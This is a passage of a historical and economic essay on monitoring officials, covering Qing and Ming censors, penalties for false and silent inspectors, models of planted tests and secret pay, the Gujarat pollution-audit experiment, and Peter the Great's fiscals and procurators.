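Now suppose that half the time all three rely on the same clerk and share a single judgement, and that otherwise they judge independently. The chance that they all miss the fraud becomes

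0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.1635,

or about 16%, which is six times as high. Mistakes that several monitors tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors.

Hiring more inspectors hardly helps. Even with ten, the chance that they all miss the fraud stays just above 15%, because the clerk still misleads all of them at once. The ruler gains more by keeping three inspectors and finding them better sources. If they then share a judgement only a quarter of the time, the chance falls to 9.5%.

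Agreement among three spies is also weaker evidence when they share a judgement. If each would wrongly accuse an innocent minister 10% of the time, three independent spies would all do so in one case in a thousand. If they share a judgement half the time, they would all accuse him in about one case in twenty. The Qing emperors who compared private letters from officials eager to please them had the same problem.

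The ruler must also decide how many spies have to agree before he acts. Suppose three independent spies each detect a real fraud 70% of the time and falsely accuse an innocent minister 10% of the time. If the ruler waits for all three to agree, he will catch only 34% of frauds. If he acts on any single report, he will catch 97% of them, but he will also act against an innocent minister 27% of the time.

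### Six superiors and one register

Qing magistrates had at least six superiors whose duty was to see that they heard lawsuits promptly. In *清代州县词讼积案与上级的监督* (2019), Deng Jianpeng studied why their supervision achieved so little. A county magistrate could settle ordinary disputes over land, debt and marriage without sending them up for review. From 1723 he had to record each such case in a monthly register, with the dates he accepted and closed it. The register went to the prefect, the circuit intendant, the province's judicial and financial commissioners, the governor and the governor-general.

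All six depended largely on what the magistrate chose to write. In the first decade of the twentieth century Fan Zengxiang, a senior official in Shaanxi who had once been a magistrate there, found that most registers listed two or three suits a month. Deng estimates from other records that most counties took in at least 30. The magistrate of Sanyuan reported no ordinary suits at all in the fourth month of one year, and exactly one every five days in the fifth. Fan told him to dismiss the secretary responsible. Magistrates knew that a superior could criticise a judgment in the register but would probably never hear of one they had left out. Six people who read the same false register will make nearly the same errors, so the last five add very little.

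The rules required circuit intendants to go to the county and compare the register with the files, but many never did. When Zhang Jixin took over a circuit in Shanxi in 1839, he found that his predecessors had heard no cases. Later, as judicial commissioner of Sichuan, Zhang recorded serious abuses by magistrates in his private memoir but did little to punish them.

Superiors had reasons to leave magistrates alone. Under the rules, a prefect or intendant who failed to report a magistrate's falsified register was punished along with him. The court intended this to make superiors vigilant, but it also meant that a superior who exposed an old deception had to admit he had missed it. Many superiors also took money. In 1839 an official in the capital alleged that the counties of Guangxin, in Jiangxi, each gave their prefect between several hundred and 1,000 ounces of silver a year, and that this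 made him reluctant to hear appeals against them. The emperor asked the governor of Jiangxi to investigate. The governor denied that the practice existed, and the matter ended there.

A case from Sichuan in 1848 resembles Juvenal's joke about guards whose guilt keeps them quiet. Investigators found that Zhu Zaidong, a magistrate who had lost his post, was more than 90,000 ounces of silver short in his accounts. Zhu announced that his superiors at every level had taken gifts from him, and that he had proof and would take it to Beijing. The governor-general let him off with a demotion.

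New governors sometimes exposed the backlogs they inherited, as the theory of rotation predicts, but they had left backlogs of their own elsewhere. In 1807 Wen Chenghui, newly in charge of the province around Beijing, reported a large number of unfinished cases there and accused the two provincial commissioners. His successor in Fujian then reported nearly 3,000 unfinished cases at the governor's office Wen had just left. In 1819 Wen's successor as judicial commissioner of Shandong accused him of jailing innocent people and neglecting old cases, and the emperor exiled Wen to the far north-west. Deng concludes that officials learned from such examples to protect one another, since anyone who exposed a predecessor might be exposed next.

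Part of the backlog came from a shortage of magistrates rather than from dishonesty. China's population grew from about 100 million to 400 million under the Qing, while the number of magistrates stayed between about 1,200 and 1,500. Emperors kept ordering governors to supervise more strictly, but accurate registers would mainly have shown them that the country needed more judges.

### Rivals who compete to accuse

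Monitors who are real rivals may accuse one another too readily. The Ming founder blamed this for the ruin of the Yuan, the Mongol dynasty he had overthrown. Its last censors, he recalled, used the law to pursue private grudges. One man would bring down another's relatives, the victim would entrap the first man's friends, and they went on poisoning each other like snakes and scorpions until the dynasty fell. He had reason to make the Yuan look bad, but his own successors ran into similar trouble.

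Every six years the Ming court reviewed officials in the capital. Censors and supervising secretaries had always been allowed to impeach one another, but from 1527 the court required them to follow the review by accusing colleagues it had missed. Thirteen censors lost their posts through the review and the accusations. Zhang Cong, who had taken charge of the Censorate, then held another review, removed twelve more, and issued seven articles to control the rest.

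An official who knew of no wrongdoing still had to name someone, so the obligation favored those who held grudges. Chen explains that people who have to accuse their colleagues may attack them excessively or keep quiet for fear of attack. Some officials used the rule for revenge, while others submitted harmless charges because a serious one would invite another in return. Governors and regional inspectors also quarreled, and in 1532 a deputy head of the Censorate complained that they accused each other until both were disgraced.

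The emperor ended the compulsory accusations in 1538 because, he said, officials were using them to settle scores and drive out good men. He returned the job of judging the censors and the supervising secretaries to the Ministry of Personnel and the heads of the Censorate, though in the same edict he criticised both for lax supervision.

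## Penalties for false and silent inspectors

Ming officials used compulsory accusations for revenge even though Chinese law had punished false accusers for more than a thousand years. The usual rule, *fanzuo*, gave a false accuser the punishment for the crime he had alleged. Under the Tang Code, a man who falsely accused his neighbour of a crime that carried a year of penal labour had to serve the year himself. The same article covered officials whose job was to impeach others, but only if they made a false charge for private reasons.

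The Ming Code, which reached its final form in 1397, was harsher. It ranked punishments in degrees, from ten strokes of a light stick up to death, and a false accuser usually received a punishment two or three degrees heavier than the one for the crime he had alleged. If the court had already executed his victim, the accuser had to be executed too. If the truth came out before the execution, he received 100 strokes, the most distant exile and three years' labour. These penalties also applied to a censor who made a false impeachment for private reasons.

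The condition about motive protected a censor who made an honest mistake, but the court had to decide why he had written his report. At times rulers also let censors act on hearsay, which reduced the risk of being punished for a mistake but also made it harder to prove that a censor had lied.

Lai Junchen, once deputy head of the Tang Censorate, was notorious for false accusations. He served the Empress Wu in the 690s by accusing people of treason and torturing them until they confessed. He destroyed many innocent people but was not punished for it until he threatened the empress's family. According to the *Zizhi tongjian*, an eleventh-century chronicle by Sima Guang, he planned in 697 to accuse her nephews and her daughter, but they accused him first. The judges sentenced him to death, and the empress kept their report for three days before she agreed.

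The Ming founder threatened false accusers but also paid well for accusations. *The Mandate of Heaven and The Great Ming Code* (Jiang, 2011) counts 21 articles that reward accusers among the Code's 460. The most generous concerned "treacherous cliques" of officials. An official who reported one rose two ranks and received the criminals' property. An ordinary subject received the property and either a government post or 2,000 ounces of silver. The court put the chief minister Hu Weiyong to death in 1380 and executed more than 30,000 people as members of a clique around him. It executed more than 10,000 in the case of the general Lan Yu in 1393. Because the emperor was eager to find conspirators, an accuser had little reason to fear that a court would find his charge false.

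### Heavier penalties for corrupt censors

The Ming Code also had a separate article on censors and other surveillance officials who took money. It raised their punishment two degrees above that of other officials. An ordinary official who took 20 strings of cash to bend the law faced 60 strokes and a year of penal labour, while a censor faced 80 strokes and two years.

The article covered much more than bribes. Xu Biqi's 1994 thesis on the offence, *明律中的風憲官吏犯贓罪*, lists the acts it covered in places under inspection. An inspector could not demand or borrow goods there, accept presents, or make an excessive profit by trading. He committed an offence if he failed to pay for a purchase within a month, or kept borrowed clothes or utensils for that long. He also could not borrow an ox or a horse for private use. These rules made it harder to disguise a bribe as a loan or a bargain. They also gave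 hostile witnesses many minor acts to report, since an inspector who had toured a province for a year had probably borrowed something.

The heavier scale made no difference for the largest bribes, because any official who took 80 strings to bend the law already faced strangulation. Under the Code's general rules, extra degrees could not turn exile into death unless an article expressly said so. The added degrees applied mainly to small and medium-sized bribes, although a rich family with a serious crime to hide could offer far more.

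In 1428, censors accused Liu Guan, the head of their own Censorate. According to the *Ming shi*, the dynasty's official history, Liu defended himself until the emperor produced secret reports from other courtiers, one of which described bribes of as much as 1,000 ounces of silver. Liu then confessed. The emperor meant to execute him but spared him because two grand secretaries pleaded for his life. Instead, the emperor sent Liu's son to serve as a soldier in Liaodong, in the far north-east, and ordered Liu to go with him. Liu died there.

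Earlier, in 725, the Tang emperor Xuanzong had complained, as Zhang recounts, that prefects and magistrates lined the roads to greet touring censors, who treated them worse than servants. He ordered that in future the local officials be punished and the censors demoted. This gave the local officials a reason to stop the flattery, but also to conceal any that had already taken place.

### A hundred days without a memorial

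Silence is harder to punish than a false charge, because it leaves no document to examine. The Song dynasty had a crude remedy: by custom, a censor who submitted no memorial in his first hundred days suffered a penalty for disgracing the Censorate. Song writers told a story about a censor named Wang Ping, who had almost reached the limit without accusing anyone. His colleagues assumed that he was preparing something important, but his memorial complained about a hair in the emperor's food.

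The person who told the story may have embellished it, but the trick would have worked because the rule treated a complaint about a hair in a dish the same as one about a minister who sold offices. Complaining about the kitchen was also much safer, since the inspector could show the hair as evidence and the cooks had no allies on the council.

Ming rulers tried to punish silence about wrongdoing. Chen Guoping describes an order of 1421 that sent upright surveillance officials around the counties and told censors to check their findings. If a later inquiry discovered that they had failed to recommend good men or impeach bad ones, the official who had made the assessment would bear the blame, whether he had been idle, corrupt or simply deceived. A narrower edict of 1449 let the heads of the Censorate arrest touring censors who failed to keep local officials in order, and threatened anyone who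 knew of such failings and did not report them. A man who had kept quiet for money could therefore say that he had known nothing.

In practice, the court more often removed unsatisfactory censors through evaluations of their general fitness. In 1429 a deputy head of the Nanjing Censorate had 13 censors demoted or dismissed, and in 1455 the head of the Censorate demoted 12. Evaluations did not require proof that a censor had known of a particular crime, so they caught idle censors whom the law on silence would have missed, but they also gave superiors an easy way to get rid of troublesome censors.

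### How one penalty undoes the other

An honest inspector is rarely certain. He has a suspicious register, a frightened clerk and perhaps a witness with a grudge. Suppose he thinks the magistrate is guilty with probability q. If he makes an accusation and a later inquiry upholds it, he gains R. If the inquiry rejects it, he loses F, the penalty for a false accusation. If he reports nothing at all, he loses S, the penalty for silence. He does better to accuse the magistrate when

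q > (F − S) / (R + F).

If the reward is 10, the penalty for a false accusation is 90, and silence carries no penalty, an inspector should accuse only when he is at least 90% sure. Many guilty magistrates will escape, because evidence that strong is rare. If the ruler sets the penalty for silence at 40, the inspector will accuse anyone he thinks is at least 50% likely to be guilty. At 80, he will accuse a man he thinks is only 10% likely to be guilty. The ruler can choose how certain inspectors must be, but with these two penalties alone he cannot make them better informed. An inspector who can find a trivial but real fault to report escapes both penalties.

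The legal scholar and official Lu Wenshu had noticed a similar imbalance among judges in the first century BCE. In a memorial that Zhang quotes, he complained that harsh judges gained a reputation for public spirit while fair ones often got into trouble later. He urged the emperor to stop punishing people for slandering the government, so that they would speak more frankly.

The Ming article on treacherous cliques put officials in an even worse position. It prescribed beheading for anyone whose slanders led the throne to execute a person, for an official who used clever words to win mercy for a condemned man in order to make himself popular, and for one who obeyed superiors by implicating the innocent or clearing the guilty. Jiang notes that a person could commit most of these offences without belonging to any group. An official who believed that a colleague was innocent therefore took a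 serious risk by defending him and a similar one by helping to convict him, so he was safest avoiding the case altogether.

### How much punishment honesty requires

Becker and Stigler's rule about the future reward that a dishonest official stands to lose applies equally to penalties. For an inspector who cares only about his own gain, honesty pays when

p × F > B,

where p is the probability that his superiors catch him, F is the penalty and B is the bribe. Suppose a landowner offers an inspector ten years' salary to ignore a fraud, and the chance of detection is 5%. The penalty must be worth more than 200 years' salary. Dismissal falls far short of this. An inspector with 20 years left to serve would lose at most 20 years' salary, so at the same odds, the threat of dismissal deters only bribes of less than a year's pay. To deter the landowner's bribe, the ruler would have to raise the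 chance of detection above 50%.

A ruler who can't do that has to threaten penalties that are hard to measure in money, such as death, mutilation or the enslavement of a man's family. Savage penalties therefore suggest that detection is weak, although a cruel ruler might impose them anyway. Peter the Great, who gave his informers wide powers, executed an investigator, Mikhail Volkonsky, and a chief informer, Aleksei Nesterov. By the same formula, the heavier Ming penalties for censors could do little. If two years of labour is twice as bad as one, doubling the sentence only makes up for a censor being half as likely to be caught as an ordinary official, and few people were in a position to catch a censor at all.

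Very severe penalties can also make detection less likely. A clerk may be willing to report an inspector who would at worst be dismissed, but hesitate if the inspector could be executed. The inspector also has more to lose, so he will pay more for the clerk's silence, as in Strulovici's chain of monitors. A court may refuse to apply a legal penalty it finds excessive. When the Tang emperor Taizong wanted to behead a county magistrate for using gatekeepers as private servants, the censor Li Qianyou objected that the offence was minor and that the law belonged to everyone, not to the emperor alone. Taizong gave way and later promoted Li.

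Fear of punishment did not make the judicial offices honest in the Ming founder's later years. The casebook that Tam studied, which followed three collections of terrible punishments published between 1385 and 1387, has a chapter on junior and middle-ranking officials who went on committing crimes. They included officials in the central offices that handled military and judicial affairs. These men worked close to the emperor and still took bribes, even though some of them helped to run the system of punishment. The casebook cannot show how many other officials the executions deterred.

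### Planted tests

To raise p, the ruler has to create situations in which he already knows the truth. In 626, soon after he took the throne, Taizong was worried about bribery among his clerks and tested them by secretly telling his attendants to offer them bribes. A clerk in the office that supervised the gates accepted a roll of silk, and Taizong wanted to execute him. According to the *Zizhi tongjian*, the minister Pei Ju agreed that a clerk who took bribes deserved death, but said that the emperor had trapped the man into breaking the law. Taizong accepted the criticism.

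Taizong had tested whether a clerk would take a bribe, but a ruler who worries about silence needs to know whether an inspector would report one. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed a contract for this purpose. The monitor's work takes effort, and nobody else can see what he observes. If everyone he watches behaves well, he can stop looking and report that all is in order. His report will be correct, so his superior cannot punish him for it. Once the people he watches realise that he has stopped looking, they have no reason to go on behaving well.

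Rahman's solution is for the superior to occasionally tell someone, in secret, to break the rules. The monitor earns a reward for reporting the violation, and since he doesn't know when one will happen, he has a reason to keep looking. Almost everyone still follows the rules almost all the time, which economists call virtual enforcement.

Suppose the effort of a proper inspection is worthwhile to an inspector only if he expects to earn more than 2 from it, and the ruler arranges a violation on one visit in twenty. If a careful inspector always finds the violation, the reward for finding it must exceed 40, since a one-in-twenty chance of 40 is worth 2. If the ruler arranges a violation on only one visit in a hundred, the reward must exceed 200. The average payment per visit is the same in both cases, so the ruler can keep arranged violations rare if he can pay a large reward when an inspector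 finds one.

The inspector might try to collect the reward by reporting a violation everywhere. To prevent this, the ruler can deduct a little from his pay whenever he reports one that nobody arranged. With one arranged violation in twenty visits, a deduction of just over 2.1 makes reporting violations blindly worse for him than inspecting properly. This works in a model where people break the rules only on instruction, but real magistrates also stole on their own initiative. An inspector who discovered a genuine theft would lose money for reporting it unless the ruler sent someone to confirm it.

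The test also has to stay secret. A magistrate whom the emperor told to falsify a register could sell that information to the inspector, who would then find the false entry and ignore the others. The arrangement therefore needs a trustworthy person to plant the violations and record them. His job is easier than a senior inspector's because he only needs to know what he planted, while the inspector has to discover the truth about an entire province.

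### Bribes that are hard to price

Another way to improve the odds is to make bribes fail more often. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) consider a ruler who pays inspectors different amounts and keeps the amounts secret. An inspector who hides a crime may lose his job, so the smallest bribe he will accept depends on how much the job is worth to him. An official who doesn't know the inspector's pay has to guess how much to offer, and may offer too little.

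Suppose a crime is worth 10 to an official, and he will lose 20 if the inspector reports him. If the inspector hides the crime, there is a 25% chance that the ruler will find out and dismiss the inspector. If all inspectors are paid the same, the ruler must pay each one 40 more than he could earn elsewhere. An inspector who hides the crime then expects to lose 10 (25% of 40), so he wants a bribe of at least 10, which is everything the official gained from the crime.

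Now suppose that half the inspectors receive the extra 40 and half receive nothing extra, and that only the inspectors know who gets which. If the official offers 10, any inspector will accept, but the official has no profit left. If he offers almost nothing, he has an even chance of meeting an inspector without the extra pay, who accepts and lets him keep his 10. Otherwise the inspector reports him, and he ends up 10 worse off. On average he gains nothing. The ruler has removed the profit from crime at an average cost of 20 per inspector, half the cost of paying everyone the extra 40. The cheapest spread of payments that achieves this still gives half the inspectors nothing extra, but gives the others various amounts up to 40, and costs about 12.3 on average.

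The scheme works only if a well-paid inspector cannot prove his pay, which he might like to do to demand a larger bribe. His word alone would not prove it, since a badly paid inspector would make the same claim, but a treasury document could. The ruler also has to keep to the planned mixture of high and low pay. If his budget is fixed, he saves nothing by departing from that mixture, so his promise is more credible than those of Myerson's ruler, who profits from dismissing his governors.

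Secretly varying inspectors' pay does not always help. Some inspectors have stronger consciences than others, so the official may already be unsure how much to offer. If the ruler then varies their pay, some become unusually cheap to bribe, and these may help the official more than the expensive ones hurt him. Whether this happens depends on how scruples are distributed among inspectors, which a ruler could hardly know. But according to Ortner and Chassang, varied pay is better if the official's best bribe under uniform pay would be at most half of what prosecution would cost him.

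They also show how a ruler could learn from the reports he receives. The total number of reports is a poor guide, because a change in pay affects both how much crime there is and how much of it inspectors report. In India, for example, having more women in local government led to more reports of crimes against women, while the number of those crimes fell. But if inspectors on different pay work at the same time and officials can't tell them apart, they all encounter the same amount of crime, so the ruler can compare how much each group reports. A small shift towards a mix of pay that would produce more reports from the same officials, at the same total cost, should reduce crime.

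Ortner and Chassang compare the well-paid group to undercover police. In a New York operation called Ampscam, police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them into approving poor work. Contractors who had heard of the operation had to worry that any inspector might be a police officer, even though most were genuine.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

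The clearest evidence that better checks can make monitors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a study conducted with the state's environmental regulator. Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and send a report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported that a plant polluted too much could expect to lose it as a client, so he had a reason to lie even without a bribe.

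The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the others under the old one. In the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. Auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, so plants could not reward or punish them through their pay. Independent technical staff also visited a random fifth of the plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

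The researchers also measured pollution at plants under the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but 59% did according to the back-checks. Many reported readings fell just below the legal limit, though few true readings did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to make such a false report. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. This suggests that the reform changed auditors' behavior rather than just bringing in more honest people.

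Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure that puts different pollutants on one scale. The worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations. Accurate monitoring was useful here because the regulator was willing to act on the results.

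Most of the auditors in Gujarat stopped lying, though they faced no threat of exile or death. The experiment introduced several changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment and central pay reduced what an auditor could gain from lying (B in the earlier formula), while back-checks raised the chance of exposure (p). If a back-check always exposed a lie, a 20% chance of one would make a penalty of a little over five times the bribe enough to deter lying. With a 5% chance, the penalty would have to be more than twenty times the bribe.

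The back-checkers could have taken bribes too. But they worked under the researchers' supervision for a limited time, and the plants had no control over who came or what they earned. A permanent programme would need some way to keep back-checkers honest after the researchers left.

### Who decides that a report was false

A penalty for a false report is only as reliable as the person who decides that the report was false. If that person is another inspector, the regress has only moved up a level. According to *唐における侍御史知雑事と御史台の変容* (小野木 2018), one of the censors' own senior colleagues had the power to discipline them during the first half of the Tang. This helped the Censorate govern itself, but it also made the penalties depend on that colleague's honesty.

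Under the Ming, the emperor decided every impeachment, so a censor who made a true accusation could still be punished as a liar if the emperor, or someone who controlled access to him, preferred not to believe it. In the 1620s the censor Zuo Guangdou drew up charges of 32 capital offences against Wei Zhongxian, the eunuch who dominated the court. Zuo died in prison. Because Wei had so much influence over who was found guilty, the penalty for false accusation protected him rather than the people he persecuted. Kautilya's king similarly risked punishing truthful spies when he punished those whose accounts differed.

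The regress can end when an inspector reports facts that someone else can check directly. In Gujarat, a second technician could measure emissions from the same chimney, and his reading did not depend on anyone's reputation or motives. Because emissions vary from day to day, one mismatch proved little, and the researchers had to compare averages over many readings. A Ming official could similarly recount a granary. But a second inspector looking into a private bribe could only ask the two men involved what had happened, and someone then had to decide whether to believe them.

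## Peter the Great's fiscals and procurators, 1711 to 1722

Between 1711 and 1722, Peter the Great tried many of these remedies, creating a Senate, a corps of informers, investigative offices run by Guards officers, and a procuracy. When one set of monitors disappointed him, he usually left it in place and added another.

Peter's own reforms had created much of the need for fiscals and procurators. In *Строители Империи*, a set of biographies of Peter's officials, Serov (2023) argues that the government created posts faster than it could find competent people to fill them. Paperwork grew, civil service lost prestige compared with the army, and crime by officials rose sharply.

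### The Senate and its informers

Peter created the Senate as a stopgap in February 1711, appointing nine men to govern while he was away fighting the Turks. His decree of 2 March on the Senate's duties called money "the artery of war", as quoted in *Reformy skarbowe Piotra Wielkiego*, a study of his financial reforms (Gaca, 2010). The Senate had to raise that money, and it also took over auditing the state accounts. The same decree ordered the Senate to appoint fiscals, and another, three days later, explained their purpose.

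The chief fiscal could come from any rank. He was to secretly watch all government business, look for unjust verdicts and thefts of revenue, and summon offenders before the Senate, however senior they were. If he proved his case, he and the treasury each received half of the fine. If he failed, nobody could hold it against him or even show annoyance, on pain of severe punishment and the loss of all their property.

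A fiscal could profit from a true accusation and lose nothing by a false one, so he had reason to accuse anyone he even faintly suspected. In a sermon in March 1712, Stefan Yavorsky, the acting head of the Russian Church, objected that the law let a fiscal disgrace anyone he chose and suffer nothing if he could not prove the charge.

Peter changed the rules on 17 March 1714. According to the Presidential Library's *The decree "On position of informers" issued*, the decree still excused a fiscal who got some of his facts wrong, because he could not be expected to find out everything exactly. If his whole accusation was false but made without greed or malice, he paid a small fine, so that he would investigate better next time. A fiscal who lied deliberately now faced the punishment the accused would have suffered, much as a false accuser did in China.

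The decree also cut the accusing fiscal's reward from half of the fine to a quarter. The treasury still took half, and the remaining quarter went to the provincial fiscal above him for common use. This made it cheaper to bribe a fiscal to stay silent. If an official faced a fine of 1,000 rubles, a bribe now had to exceed a reward of 250 rubles rather than 500. In Strulovici's model, the reward must at least equal what the official stands to lose, and both rewards fell well short of that.

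Fiscals also had no salary. The Presidential Library describes them as living by "self-feeding", which in practice meant extortion and bribes. They could enter any government office and ask to see its papers, and they took denunciations from private individuals. Each province was to have four of them, including a provincial fiscal who inspected the town fiscals once a year.

The fiscals' greatest difficulty was having to bring their cases to the Senate, where the accused might have friends or even be a member. Fiscals complained to Peter that senators insulted them at hearings, and that one senator, Prince Yakov Dolgorukov, had called them antichrists and rogues. Aleksei Nesterov, who became chief fiscal, did not trust his colleagues. He told Peter that they were all nobles who stood together, and that he was alone among them except for his son, whom he was training as a fiscal.

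Nesterov was nevertheless effective. Serov and Fedorov (2016), in *Cases and Fates of Russian Investigators*, credit him with an important part in starting criminal cases against senior officials between 1713 and 1718. One group of cases concerned men who had used other people's names to win government supply contracts at inflated prices. In 1715 two senators, Grigory Volkonsky and Vasily Apukhtin, had their tongues burned with a hot iron for it. The Senate was supposed to judge the fiscals' accusations, but it plainly needed watching too. In November 1715 Peter appointed an inspector, Vasily Zotov, to sit in the Senate and report members who neglected his decrees.

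### Guards officers as investigators

Peter had already begun to take the most serious cases away from the civil administration. On 25 July 1713 he put Prince Mikhail Volkonsky, a major in the Semenovsky Guards, in charge of Russia's first office for investigating crimes before trial. Peter knew many Guards officers personally, and they owed little to the senators and governors they would investigate.

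*Investigator under Investigation* (Redin, 2024) describes Volkonsky's commission. Aleksei Kurbatov, the vice-governor of Arkhangelsk, had accused two brothers, Dmitry and Osip Solovyov, of smuggling goods abroad. Volkonsky went to Arkhangelsk to investigate them, but as soon as he arrived he opened an investigation into Kurbatov. He seems to have done so under the influence of Prince Aleksandr Menshikov, Peter's closest favourite, who had links to the Solovyovs' crimes.

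Peter approved both investigations, so Volkonsky had not formally disobeyed him. Kurbatov may also have had something to hide, and he died in 1721 with the case against him still open. But the officer who was supposed to establish whether a crime had happened was now investigating the man who had reported it. This gave anyone else in Arkhangelsk who knew about the smuggling good reason to keep quiet.

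In 1716 Volkonsky was convicted of taking bribes and breaking the rules of procedure, and Peter removed him from the case. A military court sentenced him to death, Peter confirmed the sentence, and a firing squad shot him. Many accounts date the execution to December 1717, but Redin, who found new sources on the case, puts it in early November. Redin attributes the severity and speed of the punishment largely to Peter's anger at a betrayal of his personal trust. Peter also meant it as a warning to other investigators.

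Menshikov kept his position. Peter fined him heavily in other corruption cases but went on using him, as the Kangxi emperor did with Mingzhu. Volkonsky's fate gave investigators reason to think that failing the tsar was dangerous, but no assurance that they could safely pursue his favourite.

Peter kept using the method after Volkonsky's death. On 9 December 1717 he set up a new group of investigative chancelleries, each under a senior Guards officer with other officers as assessors, so a suspect had to bribe or deceive more than one person. The Investigative Committee of Russia, a present-day agency that regards these offices as its forerunners, counts 15 of them by 1720 in its account *The Tzar's Order*. The chancelleries answered directly to Peter and investigated dozens of governors and senators.

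Their work could ruin a useful official as well as a corrupt one. Kirill Naryshkin had governed the north-western districts effectively for about fifteen years when he became governor of Moscow in 1716. Redin (2020) describes how his career then collapsed amid bad relations with the Senate and pursuit by investigators and other officials, while he was also coping with his wife's death and heavy property losses. A governor could spend much of his time answering the many offices entitled to make demands of him.

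### The governor of Siberia

Prince Matvei Gagarin's fall was the system's greatest success. As governor of Siberia, thousands of kilometres from the capital, he controlled the fur trade and the caravan route to China. He stole large amounts of money and goods from the crown, then destroyed the accounts to prevent an audit.

Peter repeatedly received reports of Gagarin's abuses, and Nesterov was the most persistent accuser. Peter gave the case to Prince Vasily Dolgorukov, a Guards major who headed one of the early chancelleries. The investigation came to nothing, and according to the Investigative Committee, people said Gagarin had bribed his way out.

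Nobody seems to have proved the rumour, but Dolgorukov had another possible reason to be lenient with Gagarin. The senator Yakov Dolgorukov, who had called the fiscals antichrists, was a cousin of the investigator's father. Serov (2011), in *M. A. Kosoi – a Mason, a Heretic and an Ober-Fiscal*, notes that Yakov was caught in large-scale abuses in the trade with China. A thorough inquiry into Gagarin's dealings in that trade might have led back to the investigator's family.

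No monitor had shown that Vasily Dolgorukov mishandled the Gagarin case when Peter had him arrested in February 1718 for an unrelated reason, his links with Tsarevich Aleksei. Aleksei, Peter's son, had fled abroad, and Peter suspected him of treason. A special court stripped Dolgorukov of his ranks and property and exiled him.

By then Gagarin's case had gone to one of the new chancelleries, under Major Ivan Dmitriev-Mamonov. Captain-Lieutenant Avraam Shamordin joined it as an assessor in 1718, and in January 1719 Peter assigned another Guards major, Ivan Likharev, who went to Siberia to collect evidence. The accounts had been destroyed, so the investigators needed witnesses who had seen the money and goods change hands. The court condemned Gagarin to death, and he was hanged in St Petersburg in March 1721, outside the College of Justice, the central office for the courts.

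The fiscals had identified the culprit years earlier but could not convict him. Convicting him required investigators from outside the civil administration, a long journey, and a tsar willing to reopen a case that one of his own officers had dropped.

### A mason accuses the chief fiscal

While Nesterov was pursuing Gagarin, one of his own subordinates, Mikhail Kosoi, was collecting evidence against him. Kosoi was a Moscow stonemason whom the government had exiled to Siberia in 1683 for taking money from officials by force during the previous year's unrest, probably wages they owed him for a monument on Red Square. He seems to have escaped from exile, and by 1713 he was a fiscal. That April, Peter ordered him to examine the finances of Moscow's main customs house and town administration.

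In 1714 a church council led by Yavorsky cursed Kosoi as a heretic. The law punished heresy with death, but the Senate ignored both the heresy and his criminal record. Serov suspects that the Dolgorukovs protected him. In a private letter of 1716, Vasily Dolgorukov reminded his brother that he had given Kosoi his standing. Kosoi also supplied timber for Peter's ships under contract, so he made money from the government whose contractors and officials he was supposed to watch.

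In his most important case, he accused a commissioner, Vlasov, and a clerk, Skurikhin, of taking bribes and stealing 140,665 rubles, when the state's annual revenue was only a few million. Dolgorukov's chancellery began the investigation, which then passed through three others. In 1716 and 1717 Kosoi quarrelled openly with Nesterov, and he later alleged that Nesterov had obstructed the case to protect the thieves.

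After Vasily Dolgorukov fell, Nesterov retaliated by accusing Kosoi of concealing 48,000 rubles in customs duties. In the spring of 1719 Kosoi was in custody at the College of Justice, but in May Peter ordered his release on sureties. In December Kosoi submitted a long list of accusations against Nesterov to another investigative chancellery, which reported it to Peter. On 16 February 1720 Peter wrote on it, "Send to the College of Justice." The College, which was already handling Nesterov's case against Kosoi, did not investigate the accusations.

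Each man had an obvious motive to destroy the other, and a busy ruler could easily have dismissed both sets of charges as a feud. But only Peter could force an inquiry into the chief fiscal, and he had dealt with the matter in a single line.

Nesterov's downfall began with a separate complaint, which a townsman of Yaroslavl made in March 1722 against the provincial fiscal there, Savva Poptsov. The complaint reached the procuracy that Peter had created two months before, and the investigation led from Poptsov to Nesterov, who had taken bribes to cover up his subordinate's crimes. Nesterov was arrested in September. On 8 January 1723 Kosoi repeated his accusations before the High Court, a new tribunal for serious crimes by officials, and the cases against Kosoi himself were dropped. The High Court found Nesterov guilty of corruption, and he was broken on the wheel in January 1724.

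Kosoi's charge that Nesterov protected thieves now looked credible, though this did not prove that Kosoi was honest. Peter had meanwhile tried to strengthen the fiscals by creating the post of general-fiscal in January 1723. He gave it to Aleksei Myakinin, a former regimental commander with a good war record, who presumably had no part in the old feuds. Myakinin proposed Kosoi as his deputy, and in June 1724 the Senate appointed Kosoi to Nesterov's old post.

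### The tsar's eye in the Senate

The procurator-general, whose office exposed Nesterov, was a different kind of monitor. In January 1721 Peter had ordered Guards officers to take monthly turns in the Senate, with authority to arrest senators who misbehaved. On 12 January 1722 he replaced this rota with the permanent post of procurator-general. The first to hold it was Pavel Yaguzhinsky, a Guards officer and the son of a Lutheran church organist, who had risen through Peter's favour.

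A decree of April 1722 called the procurator-general the tsar's "eye". He sat in the Senate and made sure it did its business promptly and lawfully. If he thought a decision was wrong, he had to tell the senators, and if they would not change it, he could suspend it and report to Peter. Procurators in the colleges, Peter's central ministries, did the same and reported to the procurator-general. Only the tsar could put the procurator-general on trial.

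A fiscal worked in secret and looked for crimes that had already happened, while a procurator watched officials openly and could stop a bad decision before it took effect. The procurator's task was also easier, because he could see for himself whether the senators had followed the rules, whereas a fiscal had to find out what two men had agreed in private. A procurator could still miss a bribe if the decision it bought looked lawful.

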